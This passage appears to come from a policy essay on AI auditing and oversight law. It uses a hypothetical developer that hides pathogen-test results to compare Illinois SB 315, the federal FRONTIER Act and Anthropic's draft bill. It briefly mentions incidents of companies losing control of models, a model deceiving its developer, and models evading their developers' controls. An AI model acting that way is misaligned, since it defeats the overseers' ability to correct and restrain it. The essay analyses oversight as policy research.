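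AB 1 would address both the choice of auditor and the auditor's access, because the state would assign the evaluators. State assignment matters more for embedded evaluators than for visiting ones. If Larkfield could choose the evaluators who worked in its offices all year, it would look for agreeable ones, and a strict evaluator would have to work every day with the people who might replace her.

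Bauer-Kahan's office argues that the public knows about many recent incidents, in which companies lost control of their models, only because the companies chose to report them. Embedded evaluators might have noticed such incidents themselves, but working inside a company doesn't guarantee this. An evaluator who had to ask permission to open each database would have little advantage over a visitor, so the final bill should specify which systems evaluators can search without asking and whom they may tell about what they find. Rotating individual evaluators between companies every year or two would limit friendships with staff but sacrifice some of the evaluators' knowledge.

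AB 1 has only just begun its passage through the legislature, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act could preempt it.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

Independent researchers can check the work of a developer's chosen auditor without the developer's consent. If an auditor reports that Larkfield's filter is hard to bypass, anyone with an account can try to bypass it. But this testing often looks like misuse, because a researcher has to send the model requests that Larkfield's terms of service forbid. Larkfield could close her account or sue her.

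A safe harbour is a promise, made in law or by the company, that researchers won't be sued or lose their accounts if they work in good faith and follow certain rules. They might have to avoid other users' data and give the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Protection from lawsuits alone isn't enough, because a researcher whose account is closed halfway through the work can't finish it. Signatories of the EU code promise no legal or technical retaliation against independent evaluators who meet such conditions. But the promise covers evaluators the company has given access under the code, so a researcher it turned down might not be protected.

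Safe harbours make lenient auditing riskier because they raise the chance that somebody will expose it. If outside researchers raised the chance of exposure from 10 to 30 per cent in the earlier example, the loss needed to keep Larkfield's auditor honest would fall from $90 million to $30 million. Safe harbours would work better still if auditors had to publish their methods, since researchers would then know which claims to test.

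Criminals could pose as researchers, so Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours that are narrow, apply only to researchers who follow good practice, and leave everyone liable for real harm. A company could also ask researchers to register before they test the most dangerous subjects, as long as it couldn't reject those it expected to be critical. An independent body might handle the registration.

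Uninvited researchers usually have only black-box access to products already on sale. They could show that Larkfield's auditor was wrong about the filter, but not that the auditor had ignored a missing test log or a stronger model inside the company. To find out about failures like these, the public has to rely on auditors with a right to inspect records and models inside the company, and on employees willing to report what the auditors missed.

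## What must happen after an audit finds a problem

An auditor who finds a serious fault usually can't make the developer fix it. What happens next depends on who receives the report, how much of it the developer can remove, and whether the law requires the developer to fix the fault or only to respond.

Suppose an auditor reads Larkfield's complete log of the pathogen test and finds that staff ran it three times, with scores of 64, 71 and 74 per cent. They filed only the 64, and Larkfield released the model without the filter that its framework requires once a score reaches 70 per cent. The auditor finishes her report on 1 March.

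### The same finding under two laws

Under the law that the Illinois General Assembly passed, she gives the report to Larkfield and to nobody else. Under the upper tier of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, she would work for an IVO, which would send the report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time. If everyone took the maximum time allowed, the next steps would be:

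| Date | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Larkfield gets the report | Larkfield and the Under Secretary get the report |
| 15 March | Nothing due | Larkfield tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do |
| 22 March | Nothing due | The IVO tells Larkfield whether that is adequate |
| 31 March | Larkfield publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the state | Larkfield publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the Under Secretary a follow-up report with the IVO's opinion |

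In Illinois, only Larkfield and its auditor need to know about the hidden scores until 30 days after Larkfield receives the audit report. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the report, so Larkfield could delay it for months by asking for drafts and arguing about the wording. Illinois also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours, but that term covers events such as a catastrophe or a model that deceives its developer, not staff hiding a test result.

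An IVO could show Larkfield drafts too, but it has to report at least every six months and certify that the report omits no material information. Once the IVO has submitted the report, Larkfield can't persuade it to tone down the version the government reads.

Under both the Illinois law and the federal bill, Larkfield writes the public summary, and it might write that the auditor "identified opportunities to strengthen our test records". Illinois bans materially misleading statements about a developer's compliance unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The federal bill penalises misrepresentations in the follow-up report to the Under Secretary, but has no similar ban for the public summary.

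Larkfield also wouldn't have to publish its reply or the IVO's opinion of it, because the duty to publish covers only the original report. Readers of the report would learn that the IVO had found a problem but not whether Larkfield had fixed it. Larkfield could choose to publish the opinion only if it was favourable.

### Who decides what to redact

Some redactions protect the public, but the developer makes them, and it may also want to remove whatever is embarrassing.

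| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who redacts the public version | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| How officials can challenge a redaction | No procedure | No procedure in the bill | Under Secretary rules within 30 days |
| Who in government gets the full report | Nobody, as of right | Under Secretary | Under Secretary, and the federal Attorney General on request |

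All three allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The federal bill also allows redactions to protect a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Larkfield's filter is one of these, so Larkfield might try to remove all discussion of why the filter was missing. For very large developers, redactions must go no further than reasonably necessary.

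The weakest point in the Illinois law is that state officials get the same redacted report as the public. If Larkfield blacked out the two higher scores as a trade secret, the Attorney General might never learn that the model had crossed the 70 per cent threshold. Larkfield would have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why, and keep the full text. The Attorney General could sue and ask the court to order Larkfield to produce the full text, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation. The Act exempts full reports from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some, but it doesn't require developers to hand them over.

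A Larkfield employee responsible for safety incidents could tell the Attorney General about the missing scores, and the Act would protect that employee from retaliation. The Act does not clearly protect the auditor's staff in the same way, and Larkfield can bind them to confidentiality.

At the FRONTIER Act's upper tier, the federal Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in to the scheme, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction. The Under Secretary can read the full report in private before ruling. Journalists and customers can't ask for a review or get the full report through a freedom-of-information request. If Larkfield published on 31 March and an official objected on 15 April, the ruling could come as late as 15 May, 75 days after the IVO's report. The bill sets no deadline for Larkfield to publish a corrected version, though its daily penalties could apply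 until Larkfield published one.

### A duty to reply but not to repair

Suppose the IVO recommends that Larkfield install the filter it promised and extend it to requests for help with stalled laboratory procedures, which Larkfield's framework never mentioned. Larkfield agrees to install the filter but refuses to extend it, because biology companies would stop using the model. The IVO replies that this is inadequate.

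The government could make Larkfield install the filter. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the federal Attorney General could seek a court order and daily penalties. Those penalties could total $90 million if Larkfield took 90 days to comply.

The July text doesn't explicitly require Larkfield to carry out the other recommendation. Larkfield must describe the actions it has taken or intends to take. It faces penalties if it doesn't reply, lies in its follow-up report or denies the IVO access, but not simply for refusing to extend the filter. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found the same gap in the June draft, under which a developer that hired an auditor and gave it access "may not be required to actually do anything meaningful" about the recommendations. He reported that Representative Trahan's office had signalled that it might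 fix this.

Parts of the July text suggest a stronger duty. It mentions "corrective action obligations" and directs the Under Secretary to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", a clause the Under Secretary might use to require repairs. Larkfield would answer that the clause is in a list of rules for licensing IVOs, and that Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". Bullock warned that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly, and said that Congress should write an explicit enforcement power into the law.

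The Under Secretary would have slower options. One is to order a new assessment of whether Larkfield had made the corrections. Another is to change the minimum requirements for all frameworks to cover laboratory troubleshooting, which would require Larkfield to promise the extended filter and keep the promise. But changing the requirements would take a public rulemaking, and the model would stay on sale in the meantime.

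Larkfield is legally safer refusing openly than making a promise it doesn't intend to keep, which could count as a misrepresentation. If Larkfield made a sincere promise and later dropped it, the IVO would have to tell the Under Secretary within seven days of determining that it was no longer accurate. An open refusal exposes Larkfield mainly to pressure from officials, since the public wouldn't see the IVO's opinion.

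#### Broken promises in Illinois

Illinois doesn't require developers to follow an auditor's recommendations either, but the Attorney General could sue Larkfield for breaking its promise to install the filter. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation, and it doesn't automatically grow each day. The Act doesn't expressly let a court order Larkfield to install the filter, though other state laws might.

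If the filter would cost Larkfield $40 million a year in lost business, paying the penalty would be much cheaper. Even a $3 million penalty for a second violation a year later would not change that. The Attorney General could argue that each release, or each day, is a separate violation, but the Act is unclear on this.

Larkfield could also change its promise by raising the threshold for installing the filter from 70 to 80 per cent. Illinois would require it to publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, but no official would have to approve the change. Larkfield would still be liable for the old breach, but the model would now comply without a filter, and next year's auditor would have nothing to report. A developer could weaken its framework under the FRONTIER Act too, but the Under Secretary's minimum requirements might forbid it, and the IVO could report that the new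 threshold was inadequate.

### Problems that appear between reports

An IVO can't always wait for its next regular report. Suppose Larkfield installs the filter, the IVO approves it, and in September users find an easy way around it. The IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that its earlier approval no longer holds, or that a correction it recommended would no longer be enough. Larkfield then has seven days to reply, and the IVO has seven more to judge the reply. Both documents must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days after Larkfield receives the supplemental report.

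The seven-day deadline starts when the IVO reaches its conclusion, not when users first get past the filter, so an IVO that wanted to help Larkfield could delay the deadline by investigating for weeks. The July text also doesn't require Larkfield to publish supplemental reports, so a hospital could read the IVO's clean report in October without learning that the IVO had withdrawn its approval in September.

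The Under Secretary can also order a reassessment without waiting for the IVO, but the bill sets no deadline for completing one.

If the IVO determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Auditors of large developers at the lower tier and auditors in Illinois have no such duty.

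The definition of "imminent" leaves a lot of room for argument. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a very large harm, and an imminent one as "present or impending". Read broadly, this covers Larkfield's unfiltered model for as long as it is on sale. Under a narrower reading, the harm must be close, and nobody has evidence that a user is trying to make a pathogen. A lenient IVO could adopt the narrower reading and never make a referral.

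### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to only some users or uses. For example, it could bar Larkfield from letting its model answer questions about pathogens until the extended filter was working. This would be the quickest way to make Larkfield carry out a repair it had never promised.

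The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Before that, Larkfield would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. Larkfield would then have ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the application. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order, but could also appoint the hearing officer.

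A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Before it lapses, the Secretary can issue a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, and each renewal requires a new finding. If a provisional order took effect on 1 April and a final order followed 45 days later, Larkfield's model could stay off the market until 14 August without a renewal. The Secretary must lift an order early if Larkfield meets the order's conditions.

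Larkfield could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Provisional orders get much less scrutiny. No court can review one until the Secretary issues a final order, except to hear a claim that the law is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, the ordinary review never happens. A Secretary who disliked a company could therefore block its model for 45 days around a planned launch and never have to defend the evidence in court. Congress would get a copy of the order within three days, and the Secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts, but the order would already have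 disrupted the launch.

A Secretary who thinks the danger is exaggerated could also do nothing, since a referral is only a request to consider an order. Bullock noted in July that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally seemed sceptical about AI safety concerns.

The government has already removed a model from the market without a procedure of this kind. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Bullock, this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, and the company got no due process. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans, but it would also leave officials with no other way to restrict a model over such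 a risk if the Secretary refused to act.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's federal bill on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. To stop a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

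The danger would have to be imminent and meet the same casualty and damage thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act, but the draft covers fewer causes. According to Politico's account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

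Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, as under the FRONTIER Act, but the clock would start only when they finished their assessment. An evaluator who found the danger in the second week of a three-month assessment could apparently wait until the third month to report it.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defending the role of the courts. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but accepted that the standard of proof mustn't be so high that the government never uses the power. He said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers. He also said the draft bill would leave export controls in place, so it wouldn't prevent another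 ban like the one in June.

Cimino's concern about abuse is reasonable, given what happened to Fable 5 and how little a court could do about a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. But Mowshowitz points out that under the workplace safety law, a court can restrain a danger before the employer is notified. He thinks the government should restrict a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI accidents would be irreversible.

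Mowshowitz also observes that the evaluator the developer chose would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The government would then have to prove its case with evidence that evaluator gathered. Hashim adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. If Larkfield hired an evaluator that didn't look at the test log, the department would have no hidden scores to show the judge.

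Anthropic said it would revise the draft's preemption clause and was open to discussing the standard for blocking models. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

### False alarms and the cost of waiting

Blocking a model can be sensible even when the alarm is probably false. Let *s* be the chance that the auditor is right, *h* the chance of a catastrophe during the 45 days if she is, and *C* the cost of the order. With the $5 trillion catastrophe from the earlier examples, an order that would prevent it is worthwhile when

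*s* × *h* × $5 trillion > *C*

Suppose that blocking Larkfield's model for 45 days would cost the company and its customers $2.5 billion, and that *h* is one in 100. The order is worthwhile if the auditor has more than a 5 per cent chance of being right. If she has a 50 per cent chance, each day of delay in blocking the model adds $556 million in expected harm, while each day without the model costs $56 million. It would then be a mistake to leave the model on sale while a court heard the evidence.

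If *h* is only one in 10,000, the expected harm over the 45 days is at most $500 million, so blocking the whole model isn't worthwhile even if the auditor is certainly right. But suppose an order to extend the filter would cost $20 million. That order would be worthwhile if the auditor had more than a 4 per cent chance of being right. The FRONTIER Act gives the government its weakest powers over moderate risks with cheap remedies, although these may be much more common than emergencies. If the Secretary read "imminent" narrowly, no emergency order would be available, and Larkfield could refuse to extend the filter.

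### Auditors who soften their findings

Severe consequences can also make auditors less candid. An IVO that reports a "material weakness" starts an exchange of letters. An IVO that reports an imminent catastrophic risk may cause its client's main product to be shut down, and the client would probably hire a different IVO next time. The July text doesn't prohibit the client from switching. Larkfield could even replace its IVO in April and have the new one judge whether Larkfield had made the repairs.

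It is often unclear whether a risk is imminent, so even an honest assessor may report only "significant concern". In Gujarat, auditors reported most plants as just inside the legal limit, where a reading had no consequences. METR has criticised Anthropic frankly, but in reviews that had no legal force.

Making findings purely advisory would reduce this pressure, but developers could then ignore them. A better way to keep auditors candid is to have them report facts and leave the consequences to officials. For example, the law could require an IVO to notify the government at once of any test result above a preset threshold, whether or not it considered the risk imminent. The two scores above 70 per cent would then reach the Secretary without anyone having to call them an emergency. This rule would produce more false alarms, and officials who received dozens a year might stop reading them carefully.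 But a notification is far less burdensome than an order, so the threshold could be fairly low.

Congress could also let the Under Secretary order a developer to make a correction, a power stronger than sending a letter but weaker than ordering a shutdown. If Larkfield rejected a correction, the Under Secretary might have 14 days to decide whether to require it, and a court could review the decision while the repair went ahead. IVOs would have less reason to soften a report if it was likely to lead to a better filter instead of a ban. The main danger is that an overcautious IVO's mistakes could become binding, so Larkfield should be able to propose a different repair and show that it works equally well.
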